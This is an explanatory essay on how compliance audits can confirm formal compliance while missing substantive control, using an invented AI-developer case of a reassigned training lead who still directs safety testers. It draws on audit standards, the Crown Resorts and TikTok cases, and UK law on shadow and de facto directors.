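# Formal and substantive compliance in audits of safety requirements

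## What a compliance audit checks, and how a passed check can mislead

A compliance audit is an independent examination of whether an organisation has followed the rules that apply to it. The rules may come from a statute, a contract or the organisation's own published policies. An auditor gathers evidence, compares it with the rules, and reports to people who cannot easily check for themselves, such as a parliament, a regulator or the public. National audit offices audit government departments, and accounting firms audit companies. Developers of advanced AI could also be audited, because they publish safety policies and some laws now refer to those policies.

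A compliance audit can be accurate in every detail and still mislead its readers. People usually write rules to change how others act, but behaviour is hard to observe, so auditors often check something easier, such as a job title, a signed document or a date. *Formal compliance* means meeting the wording of a requirement, while *substantive compliance* means achieving its intended purpose. An organisation can have either without the other. For example, one company might rename a post and change nothing else, while another might keep its testers independent in every way that matters but never file the form its policy requires.

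### From requirement to conclusion

An audit starts from a *requirement*. INTOSAI's *ISSAI 4000 Compliance Audit Standard* (2019), written for the national audit offices that belong to the association, lists the usual sources: laws, parliamentary decisions, policies, established codes and agreed terms. Few requirements can be tested as written, so the auditor turns the requirement into an *audit criterion*, the statement against which to judge the facts. An example is "This person has no role in release decisions."

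Choosing a measure takes judgement. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022), a national reprint of the international standard for assurance on anything other than past financial statements, illustrates this with customer satisfaction. One person might count the complaints resolved to the customer's acknowledged satisfaction, while another might count repeat purchases in the three months after a first sale. Both measures are sensible, but they will give different results for the same firm.

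Under both standards, a criterion should be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Completeness and reliability can conflict. A complete criterion includes everything that could reasonably affect the reader's decisions, and a reliable one leads different auditors to the same answer in the same circumstances. For example, a criterion about job titles is very reliable, but one about whose opinions have influence in a team is closer to what the reader wants to know, though much harder to apply consistently. When the wording of a law is unclear, INTOSAI suggests that the auditor consider the intentions behind it or consult the body responsible for it.

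Auditors then gather *evidence* by inspecting documents, interviewing staff, watching procedures and repeating calculations. They need enough evidence of the right quality, and more evidence does not make up for poor quality. INTOSAI divides quality into relevance, validity and reliability. Validity, which matters most here, is the extent to which a piece of evidence represents what it purports to represent.

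The auditor compares the evidence with the criterion to reach a *finding*. IDI's *Compliance Audit ISSAI Handbook* (2026), a manual for national audit offices, includes a template for a findings matrix, and the European Court of Auditors' *Documenting an audit* calls for a simple trail that links each finding to its evidence before a reviewer sees it. Such a trail exposes findings that lack evidence, but it helps much less when the criterion itself was wrong. Finally, the auditor uses the findings to reach a *conclusion* on whether the organisation complies.

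### Limited and reasonable assurance

A conclusion comes with an *assurance level*, which is how confident the auditor claims to be in it. In a *reasonable assurance* engagement, the auditor reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and states the result positively, saying that in the auditor's opinion the organisation complies. In a *limited assurance* engagement, the auditor accepts a greater risk, does less work, and states the result negatively, saying that nothing has come to the auditor's attention to suggest that the organisation does not comply. Auditors do not normally put a number on either level. Limited assurance can range from a little more than inconsequential to just short of reasonable. Reasonable assurance is still less than certainty, because auditors work from samples and from evidence that is more often persuasive than conclusive.

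The work differs too. For limited assurance, an auditor may rely mainly on questions to staff and on comparisons of figures. For reasonable assurance, under the text that the Malaysian Institute of Accountants reprints, the auditor must also evaluate the design of the relevant internal controls, meaning the organisation's own procedures for keeping its information right. Asking the responsible staff whether those controls exist is not enough; the auditor has to find out by some other means as well. At either level, a sign that something is wrong obliges the auditor to look further. (The standard is still current. WPK's *IAASB narrow scope amendments to IAASB standards* (2026), a notice from the German chamber of auditors, describes small changes to it on the use of outside experts, and according to Accounting Today's *IAASB adds guidance on sustainability assurance* it gives way to a separate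 standard for sustainability reports in December 2026.)

The higher assurance level does not by itself close the gap between formal and substantive compliance. The level describes how strong the evidence is *for a given criterion*, and a criterion that is unsuitable at one level is equally unsuitable at the other. The auditors' model of risk has the same limit. It splits the risk of a wrong conclusion into three chances: that the information contains an error, that the organisation's controls miss it, and that the auditor's procedures miss it too. All three depend on a criterion that defines what counts as an error. The auditor has to settle whether the criterion is suitable before accepting the work. An auditor who discovers a problem with it later must consider withdrawing, and one who stays must qualify the conclusion, make it adverse or decline to give one.

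### The reassigned lead

The companies that build the most capable AI models publish *safety frameworks*, policies that set out which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for, what safeguards they trigger and who decides. Dangerous capabilities might include giving useful help to someone who wants to build a weapon or break into a computer network. Typically, one group of staff trains a model and testers probe it for those capabilities. Frameworks vary in what they require of the people involved, but they contain promises that an auditor could check.

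The following case is invented. A developer's framework forbids whoever leads a model's training from directing its safety tests, presumably because a person whose job is to finish the model should not decide how hard it is tested. The company's training lead has also been running the tests. To comply, the company formally removes her authority over them, issues a memo and redraws the organisation chart. She still leads the training, and the testers still take her instructions. An auditor then does the following.

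| Part of the audit | In the invented case |
|---|---|
| Requirement | Whoever leads a model's training may not direct its safety tests |
| Criterion | The training lead holds no position of authority over the safety testers |
| Evidence | The organisation chart and the memo |
| Finding | Authority over the tests has passed to someone else |
| Conclusion | The company complies |

The chart was up to date, the memo was authentic, and the finding follows from them. The audit failed earlier, in turning the requirement into a criterion. The rule forbids *direction*, which ordinarily means giving instructions that others habitually act on, as distinct from advice that they are free to reject. The auditor checked who holds a post, which does not show whose instructions others act on. Who holds a post is a *formal criterion*, one that an auditor can settle from titles, documents or dates without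 finding out how decisions are made.

The chart is valid evidence of who has authority on paper, but poor evidence of whose instructions the testers follow. More evidence of the same kind would not have shown whose instructions they follow either. The personnel database, the new manager's contract and a signed letter from the head of human resources would all have matched the chart, and the auditor could have offered reasonable assurance based on them.

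The weaker criterion can come from the company's own statement about its compliance. In an *attestation engagement*, the organisation measures its own compliance and the auditor checks the resulting statement. INTOSAI points out that this statement implicitly supplies the criteria, so the auditor has to judge whether they are the right ones. If the company writes that its training lead "holds no position in safety testing", an auditor who skips that judgement can confirm the sentence as written, even if it sets a weaker criterion than the requirement does. In a *direct engagement*, the auditor measures compliance and so has no such statement to take the criteria from.

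The standards don't make this failure inevitable. INTOSAI illustrates good method with a code of conduct. The auditor considers whether management has a written code and whether people follow it in practice, which a survey of employees can help to answer. Company law and accounting also have tests for control held without a title. A real case would be harder to judge than the invented one, because testers have good reasons to ask a training lead how her model works, and someone would have to distinguish her explanations from her instructions.

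### Decoupling

A passed check can mislead even when nobody is lying. Sociologists have a general account of why organisations end up with procedures that don't match their work, starting with Meyer and Rowan's *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). Researchers had long assumed that formal structure exists to coordinate work, yet they kept finding that daily work departed from it. Meyer and Rowan proposed that organisations also adopt offices, policies and procedures because the law, the professions and public opinion treat them as marks of a properly run organisation. Adopting them brings legitimacy, which brings resources and a better chance of survival, whether or not the procedures help the work.

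General rules fit particular tasks badly, and rules from different sources conflict. An organisation that held its work tightly to all of them would mostly produce a public record of its own inconsistencies. So organisations *decouple*, keeping the formal structure but letting the work diverge from it. Staff settle informally what the rules cannot, and they value colleagues who can coordinate work in breach of the rules. Inspection becomes ceremonial, because a thorough inspection would expose the gap between the structure and the work. People assume that everyone else is acting in good faith, and Meyer and Rowan say that this confidence is "in no way fraudulent". On their account, the testers might keep going to their old boss simply because she knows the model, the deadline has not moved, and the memo did not transfer her knowledge to anyone.

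Meyer and Rowan expected some organisations to decouple more than others. Customers can inspect a car, so a car maker has to keep its work fairly close to its formal structure. They expected wider gaps where outsiders struggle to judge the output, as with schools, government bureaucracies and research and development units. Safety testing seems to belong on that list, because outsiders can't easily tell a pass on a lax test from a pass on a hard one.

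Their paper is theoretical and grew out of qualitative work on schools. *Decoupling Policy from Practice* (Westphal and Zajac, 2001) provides evidence across many firms, from a study of share buybacks at large American corporations over six years. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, these firms were under pressure to show that their managers answered to shareholders, and many boards approved plans to buy back a stated number of the firm's own shares. The plans set no firm date, so management could adopt one, get credit for it, and then buy few or none of the shares. Westphal and Zajac found this more likely where top executives had power over the board, and where powerful people had learned from experience or from their contacts that such a gap between plan and practice was possible. In earlier work, they had also found that the stock market's favourable reaction to a governance policy could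 last even when the firm did not carry it out. An auditor whose criterion was "the board has approved a buyback plan" would have passed every firm with an approved plan, whether or not it bought the shares.

Power and self-interest matter in that study, but they are not the whole explanation. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, drew on 359 interviews in and around 17 multinational corporations and found that firms under identical pressure decoupled their formal structures from their actual work for different reasons. In firms without company-wide coordination, the gap could be deliberate or could emerge from local decisions, so it is weak evidence of deceit.

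The buyback firms had a policy that they did not follow. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, call this policy–practice decoupling. Drawing on a review of existing research, they argue that concentrating on it has hidden a more common and more consequential problem, *means–ends decoupling*, in which people follow the rule but the rule does not serve its purpose. Meyer and Rowan had already described an example, a large defence contractor that is paid for following the agreed procedures even if the product is ineffective. Bromley and Powell expect organisations in this position to become more complex internally, reform themselves perpetually and divert resources from their core goals, as they monitor activities whose link to results is unclear. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) applies the idea to corporate social responsibility, where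 it directs researchers to ask how a company's activities affect the environment and society, as well as whether the company carries them out.

Means–ends decoupling is a harder problem for an auditor than an unfollowed policy. An auditor who inspects the work as well as the paperwork may discover that a policy is not being followed. But if the work follows the rule, the same inspection will correctly find compliance, even though the rule may not be achieving its purpose.

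The reassigned lead could be either kind of case, depending on how one reads the rule. If "direct" means giving instructions that the testers act on, the company is breaking its rule and ought to enforce it. If "direct" means holding the post, the company is following the rule to the letter, and the rule needs rewriting. A new rule banning all contact between the training lead and the testers would be easy to check and would probably end her instructions. But it would also cut the testers off from the person who best understands the model, so they might run worse tests while fully complying with the rule.

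## How people keep control after leaving a post

In the reassigned-lead example, the company took away only the training lead's authority over the testers. The testers may still depend on her for a good performance review, computing time or an explanation of how the model works, and they may be used to asking her. A person in that position can keep *substantive control*, the power to determine what others do in practice, whether or not a title grants it.

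One real case, at an Australian casino company, is well documented because a public inquiry read the company's emails and questioned the man who had left. A similar account of TikTok is weaker evidence because it relies on what former employees told a reporter, but it shows how such an arrangement can look to staff.

### James Packer and Crown Resorts

Crown Resorts operates casinos in Melbourne and Perth and built another in Sydney. James Packer was its executive chairman from late 2007 until August 2015, and he left the board that December. He returned as a director in August 2017 and resigned again on 21 March 2018, citing personal reasons. After that he held no position at Crown, but he still controlled Consolidated Press Holdings (CPH), the private company that was Crown's largest shareholder.

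In August 2019, after newspapers reported money laundering through Crown's bank accounts, the casino regulator in New South Wales appointed Patricia Bergin, a retired judge, to lead an inquiry into whether Crown was suitable to hold a casino licence. The inquiry had Crown's internal emails and could question the people who wrote them, although some relevant documents surfaced only in November 2020. The Royal Commission into the Casino Operator and Licence, which later examined Crown's Melbourne casino for the state of Victoria, summarised the evidence about Packer.

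Five months after Packer resigned, Michael Johnston wrote to Ken Barton, a senior Crown executive, about keeping Packer informed. Johnston was CPH's finance director and one of its three nominees on Crown's board. CPH already provided services to Crown under a *services agreement*, and Johnston suggested amending it so that Crown could keep giving Packer confidential information. Crown's remuneration committee preferred a separate document, the *controlling shareholder protocol*, which Johnston signed for CPH on 31 October 2018. Under the protocol, Crown had to consider certain requirements before it shared anything confidential.

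John Alexander, then chairman and chief executive of Crown, used the protocol to tell Packer regularly about planned initiatives and board discussions. He also passed on confidential information about the board's closed sessions. Andrew Demetriou, whom Crown had appointed as an independent director, also sent Packer summaries of board meetings. In April 2019, Demetriou wrote to him: "I remain committed to serving the best interests of Crown and, most importantly, you." At the inquiry, Demetriou distanced himself from that sentence and said Crown's interests came first. When pressed, he conceded that a reasonable bystander would question his independence.

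Packer also took part in decisions. In one email exchange, Alexander raised cost cuts that would affect staff and salaries, and Packer gave them his blessing. Packer told the inquiry that Alexander had proposed the cuts and that "I agreed with his proposal". But he accepted that Alexander had sought his blessing, and that he had expected Alexander to go ahead after receiving it. The Royal Commission concluded that Packer was heavily involved in important decisions at the company, although he held no position there.

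Packer's description of the emails may well be accurate. A chief executive can write every proposal himself and still not make the decisions, if he waits for someone else's approval before acting. An auditor who searched the emails only for orders could miss this.

Johnston was closer to daily operations. Packer had invited him in 2013 to join a working group on Crown's VIP business, and Johnston regularly briefed Packer on it. From July 2017, Johnston and two executives also decided whether Crown would deal with new *junket operators*, the agents who bring wealthy gamblers to a casino. All three had to agree, so Johnston, who was CPH's finance director, had a veto over an important part of Crown's business. The three did not document their reasons. Bergin concluded that Johnston's conflicting roles had worsened many of Crown's problems with risk management and governance.

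The evidence was weaker for Harold Mitchell, another independent director and a long-standing friend of the Packer family. James Packer's father had once made him a large loan. But the inquiry had no direct evidence that James Packer influenced Mitchell, and Mitchell denied that anyone had influenced his decisions.

In her February 2021 report, Bergin found Crown unfit to hold a gaming licence, called for the chief executive and key directors to go, and recommended that Packer, who then had a 36% stake, own no more than 10% without special permission (BusinessLIVE, *Billionaire's dream casino in Sydney hangs in the balance*, 2021). She also wanted Crown to disclose any agreement to share confidential information with him (The New Daily, 2021). Johnston and another CPH nominee, Guy Jalland, resigned on 10 February, and Demetriou followed two days later. Barton, who had become chief executive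 in 2020, also left (CFO Magazine).

Packer's continued influence was only part of the reason for these findings. Bergin described it as "incidental" to whether Crown was suitable, and some of the worst failures began while he was still chairman, including Crown's failure for years to do much about probable money laundering through its accounts, which it had known about since 2014. The case is good evidence that someone can keep control after giving up a title, but weaker evidence of how much harm Packer's control did after 2018, because many of the same people had been running the company badly before he left.

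The changes at Crown also show that CPH was tied to the company in several separate ways. Business News Australia's *Packer-affiliated directors step down from Crown Resorts* reported that Crown had ended both the protocol and the services agreement in October 2020, months before the directors resigned. After the directors left, CPH still owned about 37% of the company. The Royal Commission into the Casino Operator and Licence later found Crown Resorts unsuitable to be an associate of the Melbourne casino. It took the same view of Packer and the CPH group if the group counted as an associate, which CPH disputed.

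### TikTok and ByteDance

TikTok's Chinese parent company, ByteDance, was supposed to give up control. Critics in the United States feared that the Chinese government could use the app to spy on Americans. In early 2022, TikTok began Project Texas, a $1.5 billion programme to store American users' data in the United States and put a new team in charge of any work that needed sensitive data. TikTok's chief executive, Shou Zi Chew, told Congress in 2023 that American personnel at an American company oversaw the data.

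Sternlicht (2024) interviewed 11 former TikTok employees for *Some ex-TikTok employees say the social media service worked closely...*, an article in Fortune. Many said that at least some of TikTok's operations had remained intertwined with ByteDance's and that TikTok's independence was largely cosmetic.

The account closest to the reassigned-lead example came from Evan Turner, a senior data scientist at TikTok from April to September 2022. Turner said that he at first reported to a ByteDance executive in Beijing. After the company announced its plan to keep American data in the United States, it reassigned him on paper to a manager in Seattle. But he said that someone from human resources told him on a video call that he would continue to work with the executive in Beijing. He never met the Seattle manager. He had a weekly call with the executive, lasting less than seven minutes, in which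 he reported progress on his tasks. About every two weeks, he also emailed colleagues in Beijing spreadsheets with data on hundreds of thousands of American users.

Only Turner described having one manager on paper and another in practice. Katie Puris, a former head of marketing, made a broader claim in a discrimination lawsuit against TikTok. She alleged that from 2020 ByteDance's chairman led regular meetings at which executives like her presented their achievements and planned the next two months. She also alleged that ByteDance's top management in China made TikTok's day-to-day decisions.

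TikTok did not answer Fortune's detailed questions. A spokesperson called the allegations "completely unfounded assertions brought forth by disgruntled ex-employees" with clear motives. The day the article appeared, the company also called it factually inaccurate in a public post, which the Northeast Herald reproduced. The company said that protected American data had been isolated in January 2023 and that afterwards nobody outside the new American team could access new data of that kind, with limited legal and compliance exceptions. Turner had left by then, so his account and the company's could both be true. The company's post also didn't address who had managed Turner.

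TikTok had some grounds for questioning its critics' motives. It had fired four of the 11, and four had filed complaints against it with government agencies. But speaking out was risky for them. Sternlicht (2024) had reported in an earlier article that current and former employees who disparaged TikTok could lose their shares, in some cases worth millions of dollars.

Other former staff were much less critical. One manager, who joined in 2020, said that Project Texas and its European equivalent had made a "significant difference" to the security of users' data. He said he could speak for the technology but not for the leadership's decisions. Both his account and Turner's could be true, since a company could separate its computer systems properly without changing its reporting lines. Turner's account of his own management comes from one former employee, and nobody has tested it as the Bergin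 Inquiry tested the evidence on Packer.

### The channels

No comparable case at an AI developer appears to be on the public record, but the same means of control could exist at one, and the invented company shows how they might work. All of them are ways to exert *informal influence*, meaning any effect on decisions outside the recorded chain of authority. For each, the table lists the traces it tends to leave and a formal check that a company could pass while the influence continued.

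| Channel | Traces | A formal check that misses it |
|---|---|---|
| The successor's deference or debt | Messages that seek approval before a decision; records of who chose the successor | A signed declaration of independence |
| Pay, reviews and promotion | Names on review forms, bonus decisions and promotion panels | An organisation chart with a new line manager |
| Budget and resources | Requests for staff or computing time, and the replies | A list of who may make decisions about testing |
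| System permissions | Permission lists and access logs | A completed form for the change of role |
| Expertise | Technical questions that staff send to the predecessor | A job description that makes the successor the technical lead |
| Ownership | The share register, nominated directors, shareholder agreements | A notice of resignation from the board |
| Habit | Standing meetings, mailing lists, whom staff write to first | A memo announcing the change |

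A successor may defer to a predecessor out of loyalty, or because he owes her his job. The predecessor may not need to give any instructions, because the successor asks or works out what she thinks. Alexander's first loyalty had been to Packer for many years, and when Packer made suggestions about the business, Alexander had "cause to listen". At the AI company, the training lead might have recommended the new head of testing for the post. The new head's declaration of independence could be honest and still be weak evidence, since people are poor judges of their own deference. An obligation is a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't prove influence. Mitchell's case involved a large loan but no direct evidence of influence.

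People who leave a post can keep control just as quietly by helping to decide pay. Suppose the training lead no longer manages the testers but still sits on the panel that decides their promotions. A tester who wants to be promoted will probably hesitate before failing the lead's model, even if the lead never mentions the subject. The tester's incentives would be much the same as before, although the organisation chart would show a new line manager.

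Shares can tie staff to a parent company more loosely. Sternlicht reported that TikTok paid its employees partly in ByteDance stock, which they would most likely have to sell back to the company because it was not publicly traded. Part of their pay therefore depended on ByteDance, whoever managed them on paper. But many technology companies pay staff in shares, so this is evidence of a common interest and not of who was giving instructions.

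Someone who allocates resources can stop work without forbidding it. Testing a large model takes staff and computing time. If the training lead controls the computers that both teams use, she can refuse the testers' request because the training run needs the machines that week, and her refusal might be reasonable. The testers then run a smaller test, and the record shows that the head of testing chose it. A list of who may decide on tests would not include the training lead, because officially she decided only about computers.

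Old system permissions let a person see things, and sometimes change them, after leaving the job that required them. The training lead might still be able to edit the settings for a test, or to read test results before the new head of testing does. Seeing the results first would give her time to argue about them before anyone else had formed a view. A form can truthfully record that she has left the role even if nobody has closed her accounts.

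TikTok's former staff described this problem on the scale of a whole company. In *TikTok’s effort to wall off U.S. user data only focused on the ‘front door’* (2024), Sternlicht reported that former employees claimed the company had left the back door wide open. Some of the 11 employees in Sternlicht's earlier article pointed to Lark, the messaging system that TikTok shared with ByteDance. ByteDance ran it, so in their account ByteDance's workers could see discussions among TikTok's staff, including ones about American users' data. Jon Lindsay, a cybersecurity professor at Georgia Tech, dismissed fears of spying through such tools as "paranoia", because ByteDance also sold the software to other companies and would lose customers if anyone found a back door. His argument is about deliberate spying, but a former parent company can also learn a lot through ordinary access that nobody has removed.

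A company can close the training lead's account in minutes, but it cannot take back her expertise, and it may need months to train someone who understands the model as well as she does. Until then, the testers have to rely on her explanations. When nobody else can tell whether her advice is right, it becomes closer to control. If she says a worrying result is only a fault in the test, the new head of testing is free to disagree but may have no basis for doing so.

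Ownership is the most visible of these channels and often the most legitimate. A large shareholder can vote, nominate directors and ask hard questions, and managers are supposed to take notice. Packer was still entitled to do all of this after he resigned from Crown's board. The problem was that he also approved management decisions and received accounts of closed board sessions, at a company with other shareholders and duties to a regulator. His notice of resignation accurately recorded that he had left the board, but leaving did not change his shareholding.

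People can keep control through habit alone, without any motive. Staff write to the person who answered last time, and the old weekly meeting stays in the calendar because nobody deletes it. Lindsay attributed Turner's spreadsheets to habit. He said companies do silly things during a reorganisation, and "it's hard to change your own habits", especially when the colleagues who know how to do something are still in the old place. Habit could explain the spreadsheets, but it fits less well with Turner's claim that human resources told him to keep working with the executive in Beijing, which, if true, was the company's decision.

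These channels often work together, so closing one may achieve little. The testers consult the training lead at first because of her knowledge and later out of habit, and her seat on the promotions panel makes her answers awkward to ignore. If the company removed her from the panel, she would still have her knowledge and the testers would still be in the habit of asking her.

### Telling a handover from continued direction

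A good handover also involves much of this contact, because the testers still need what the training lead knows. For a few weeks, a careful handover and continued direction could involve the same meetings. After that, they should start to differ in how long the contact lasts, what it covers and whether the successor ever decides differently.

During a handover, the successor should need to consult his predecessor less often as he learns the job, and ideally there is a date after which he no longer needs to. Packer's protocol was in force for about two years, and Crown ended it during a public inquiry. Turner's case is harder to judge this way because he worked at TikTok for only about five months and changed managers partway through, so the episode might have been a clumsy transition. Long contact doesn't prove control either, since a company may have good reason to consult a specialist for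 years.

What people talk about is usually more revealing. A predecessor can properly explain how something works, why she made a past decision, and which problems remain unsolved, but she shouldn't make choices that now belong to her successor. A training lead who explains why her model misreads a certain kind of question is helping the testers do their job, but if she tells them which tests to skip or what score counts as a pass, she is doing it for them. Alexander was consulting Packer about cuts that Crown had yet to make, which had little to do with passing on a former chairman's knowledge.

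The best evidence of whether a predecessor has kept control comes from a disagreement with her successor. If the staff followed the successor's choice over hers, her views were probably advice rather than instructions. The disagreement has to be about something she cares about, because overruling her on the format of a report doesn't show much. Company law has the related concept of a *shadow director*, someone without a seat on the board whose instructions the directors are accustomed to follow.

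A lack of disagreements is harder to interpret. The predecessor may be right most of the time, so a sensible successor will usually agree with her. The successor may also propose only what he expects her to accept, or he may have no chance to disagree. Turner said that he never met his manager in Seattle, and a manager who never meets an employee is unlikely to overrule anyone about his work.

Suppose that six weeks after the memo, the training lead advises dropping a slow and expensive test. The new head of testing listens but keeps the test, and the testers run it. That is good evidence that the handover has worked, even if they all still meet every week. If the testers instead go back to the training lead to ask whether they have to run it, the new head does not yet have the authority that should come with the post.

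## How laws and accounting standards define control without a title

In the reassigned-lead example, the rule forbids the training lead from directing the safety tests, but the auditor checked only which post she held. A better criterion would have been whether she directed the tests. Directing is a function that a person can perform under any job title, and lawmakers have long had to define such functions. If a law on company directors applied only to people with the title, anyone could avoid its duties by declining the appointment and still run the company.

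### Shadow directors

Section 251 of the UK Companies Act 2006 defines a shadow director as someone on whose directions or instructions a company's directors are "accustomed to act". The definition doesn't depend on the person's title or shareholding. A person is not a shadow director merely because the directors follow her professional advice, instructions she gives under a statutory power, or guidance she gives as a government minister.

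The courts then had to decide how far directors must submit before they count as accustomed to act on someone's instructions. In *Secretary of State for Trade and Industry v Deverill and another*, a disqualification case usually cited as *Deverell* (2001), the trial judge had pictured a board that puts itself in a "subservient role", according to Vistra's *The Deverell case*. The Court of Appeal held that this would be enough but was not always necessary. Lord Justice Morritt said that the law aims to identify people with real influence in a company's affairs, other than professional advisers. An auditor could apply his reasoning as follows:

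- Find what the outsider communicated and what the directors then did. In most cases that is enough, without proof of what either side understood or expected.
- Give little weight to labels. Something that both sides called advice can still be a direction.
- Don't look for blind obedience. Directors can think an instruction over and still be accustomed to follow such instructions. It also doesn't matter that they decide for themselves when the outsider offers no view.
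- Don't require influence over everything the company does.

Maitland Chambers' *Re Mea Corporation Ltd* summarises a case in which two people controlled how three companies used their trading income and paid their suppliers. The court considered this control critical enough to treat them as directors or shadow directors.

In the reassigned-lead example, the testers' formal freedom to refuse wouldn't settle whether the training lead was directing or only advising them. Under Morritt's view of advice in *Deverell*, people who usually take someone's advice may be accustomed to act on it. The company therefore couldn't clear itself by showing that she phrased all her messages as suggestions.

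Under this test, the judge in *Lord v Sinai Securities Ltd and others* (2004) required all the directors, or at least a consistent majority, to be accustomed to act on the person's directions. So proof that one chief executive waits for a former chairman's approval would not be enough by itself. In a paper on shadow directors' duties, Witney argues that it is quite hard to become a shadow director, since the directors must do more than seek the person's advice.

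### De facto directors

A *de facto director* does a director's job without a valid appointment. Roughly speaking, a de facto director acts openly as a director, while a shadow director works through the board and claims not to be one. Judges once treated the two as alternatives, but in *Re Kaytech International plc* (1999) Lord Justice Robert Walker thought they could overlap, because influence may be concealed, open or a mixture.

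In the leading case, *Holland (Respondent) v The Commissioners for Her Majesty's Revenue and Customs (Appellant)* (2010), the UK Supreme Court set out to examine conduct but ended up relying on form. Michael Holland and his wife had set up 42 companies to handle contractors' pay and tax. Another company, which the couple ran, was the sole director of all 42. Software calculated each dividend, then generated minutes of a directors' meeting with a copy of Holland's signature. The tax plan failed, leaving the 42 companies about £3.5 million short, and the tax authority argued that Holland was their de facto director and should repay the unlawful dividends.

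Nobody disputed that Holland made the decisions. Lord Hope said that a court must look at what a person actually did, but he then attributed everything Holland did to his post at the company that served as director. He refused to ask whether Holland was the guiding spirit of the 42 companies or had "real influence" over them, because that test would create too much uncertainty for people in Holland's position. Holland won by three votes to two. Lord Walker, dissenting, called the majority's approach "the most arid formalism". He thought someone who takes all of a company's important decisions and sees that they are carried out is acting as its director.

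The Court of Appeal drew the principles together in *Smithton v Naggar* (2014), and the High Court's *James Isilay v AVP Capital A FCPI & Ors* (2026) restates them with some from other cases. As questions for an auditor, they come to this:

1. How does the company really make its top-level decisions, and did this person take part in them, or was she able to?
2. What did she do, whatever role the company formally gave her?
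3. Could only a director properly have done it, or could a manager below the board have done it too?
4. Did she take the decisions, or did others only consult her or seek her approval? Consultation and approval are not generally enough.
5. Did the company or outsiders regard her as a director? This is relevant, but her own opinion of her role doesn't decide the matter.
6. If she had several roles, which one was she acting in? If this is unclear, she gets the benefit of the doubt.

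In *Isilay*, James Isilay, who co-founded the software company Cognism and lost his post as chief executive in 2025, alleges that investors' representatives took the company's decisions at "shadow board meetings" without him. Two of the people he accuses were only board observers. The shareholders' agreement let them attend and speak but not vote, and provided that nobody should treat them as directors. The judge still let the claim that they were de facto directors proceed. He was deciding only whether the claim could go to trial, so his ruling is not evidence that the meetings happened as alleged.

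Macfarlanes' *A director, if not by name* describes a 2023 case in which the judge found that an investor was a de facto director of a subsidiary, although he was formally a director of its holding company but not of the subsidiary itself. He discussed the subsidiary's management at meetings that one or both of its directors did not attend, wrote up the action points and instructed its lawyers. One of its two directors went along with whatever he wanted, and the other had little say.

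Solicitors Journal's *Cavendish IP Solutions v On And On Consultants* reports a starker case from August 2026. The company had no board meetings or documented decisions, and its registered director did as he was told. Another man decided which creditors to pay and eventually steered the company into liquidation. The judge found that this man was both a shadow director and a de facto director. But the court had barred the defendants from defending the claim after serious failures to disclose documents, so only the judge's questions tested the witnesses.

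Doing important work for a company does not by itself make someone a de facto director. In an earlier case that Lord Hope reviewed, a consultant had negotiated with creditors and performed some of a finance director's functions, but the court held that he was not a de facto director. St John's Chambers' *Disqualifying an alleged de facto director* (2020) describes another failed claim, in which the government accused a man of acting as a director of a restaurant business. The court found that he had not been involved in running it.

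### Disqualification

The closest legal parallel to the reassigned lead is a disqualified director, because disqualification removes a person from a role and is meant to do so in practice. Under the Company Directors Disqualification Act 1986, a court can ban someone from being a company director for a set period. Hill (2022) points out in *Directors Disqualification* that the ban is typically wider. Without the court's permission, the person also may not take any part, even indirectly, in promoting, forming or managing a company.

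Compliance with the ban on being a director is easy to check in a public register. The ban on indirect involvement stops a banned person from resigning as a director and then running the company as a consultant. The court can permit useful work in advance, so the law does not rely on the banned person to decide what is harmless.

The Act also applies to people who follow instructions. A manager who acts on instructions given without the court's permission by someone he knows to be disqualified can become personally liable for company debts. The law then presumes that he remains willing to do so unless he shows otherwise. An AI developer's framework could use a milder version of this rule by requiring testers to report any instruction from the training lead, which would give them a reason to refuse her that didn't depend on their courage.

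### Control in accounting and auditing

Accountants need a definition of control because a parent company must combine its accounts with those of the companies it controls. Otherwise, it could hide debts in a company that it ran but did not formally own. The international standard IFRS 10, *Consolidated Financial Statements* (2011), requires three elements:

1. The investor has *power*, meaning existing rights that give it the current ability to direct the activities that most affect the other company's returns.
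2. The investor stands to gain or lose according to how the other company performs.
3. The investor can use its power to affect what it gains or loses.

An investor can have power over a company without holding a majority of its votes. In one of the standard's examples, an investor holds 48% of the votes and thousands of shareholders hold the rest, none with more than 1% or any arrangement to act together. The investor has power because the others are too scattered to outvote it. In harder cases, accountants look for practical signs, such as whether the investor can choose the company's key managers without a contractual right to do so, or whether the company depends on the investor for critical technology or specialised knowledge.

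IFRS 10 also covers control through other people. A *de facto agent* is a party that acts on the investor's behalf, with or without a contract. De facto agents may include the investor's relatives and anyone who received a stake in the company as a loan or gift from the investor. An amendment that took effect in 2026 softened the wording, so that the ability to direct a party suggests but does not prove that the party is a de facto agent.

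For the training lead, the relevant activities would be choosing the tests, deciding how hard to probe the model, setting the pass mark and reporting the results. She gains if her model passes in time for its release. An administrator who maintains the testing computers might have as much practical power over the tests but has no stake in the outcome. This difference can help an auditor decide whom to examine first, but it shouldn't decide the finding, because the company's rule forbids the training lead from directing the tests whether or not she gains from it.

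Auditors have a shorter list in ISA 550, the international auditing standard on *related parties*, meaning people and organisations with close ties to the audited business. It treats these as signs that a related party has *dominant influence*:

- The party has vetoed significant business decisions.
- Managers refer significant transactions to the party for final approval.
- Managers and the board hardly debate the party's proposals.
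- The party's own dealings with the business rarely get independent review.

Dominant influence may also exist where someone played a leading role in founding the business and still plays a leading role in running it.

Under *Smithton*, seeking a person's approval doesn't generally make her a de facto director, but ISA 550 lists regular referral for final approval as a warning sign of dominant influence. A court needs strong grounds to find that someone is a director because it may then make that person pay the company's creditors. An auditor who sees a sign of dominant influence has only found a reason to investigate. In the reassigned-lead example, a habit of sending test plans to the training lead for approval should therefore prompt the auditor to investigate further, even if a court would not call her a director on the same facts.

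### Does unused power count?

Company law is fairly lenient towards people who could control others but never do. In a disqualification case discussed in *Holland*, a man owned and controlled a company that was another company's director. The government argued that he counted as a director because he was in a position to exercise a director's powers. The judge disagreed because the man had taken no step that showed him acting as a director. IFRS 10 is stricter, since an investor with the current ability to direct the relevant activities has power even if it has never used that ability.

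The sharpest dispute has been over UK sanctions on Russia, which also restrict dealings with companies that a sanctioned person controls. Under regulation 7(4) of the Russia sanctions rules, a person controls a company if it is reasonable to expect that he could, if he chose to, get its affairs run according to his wishes, "by whatever means".

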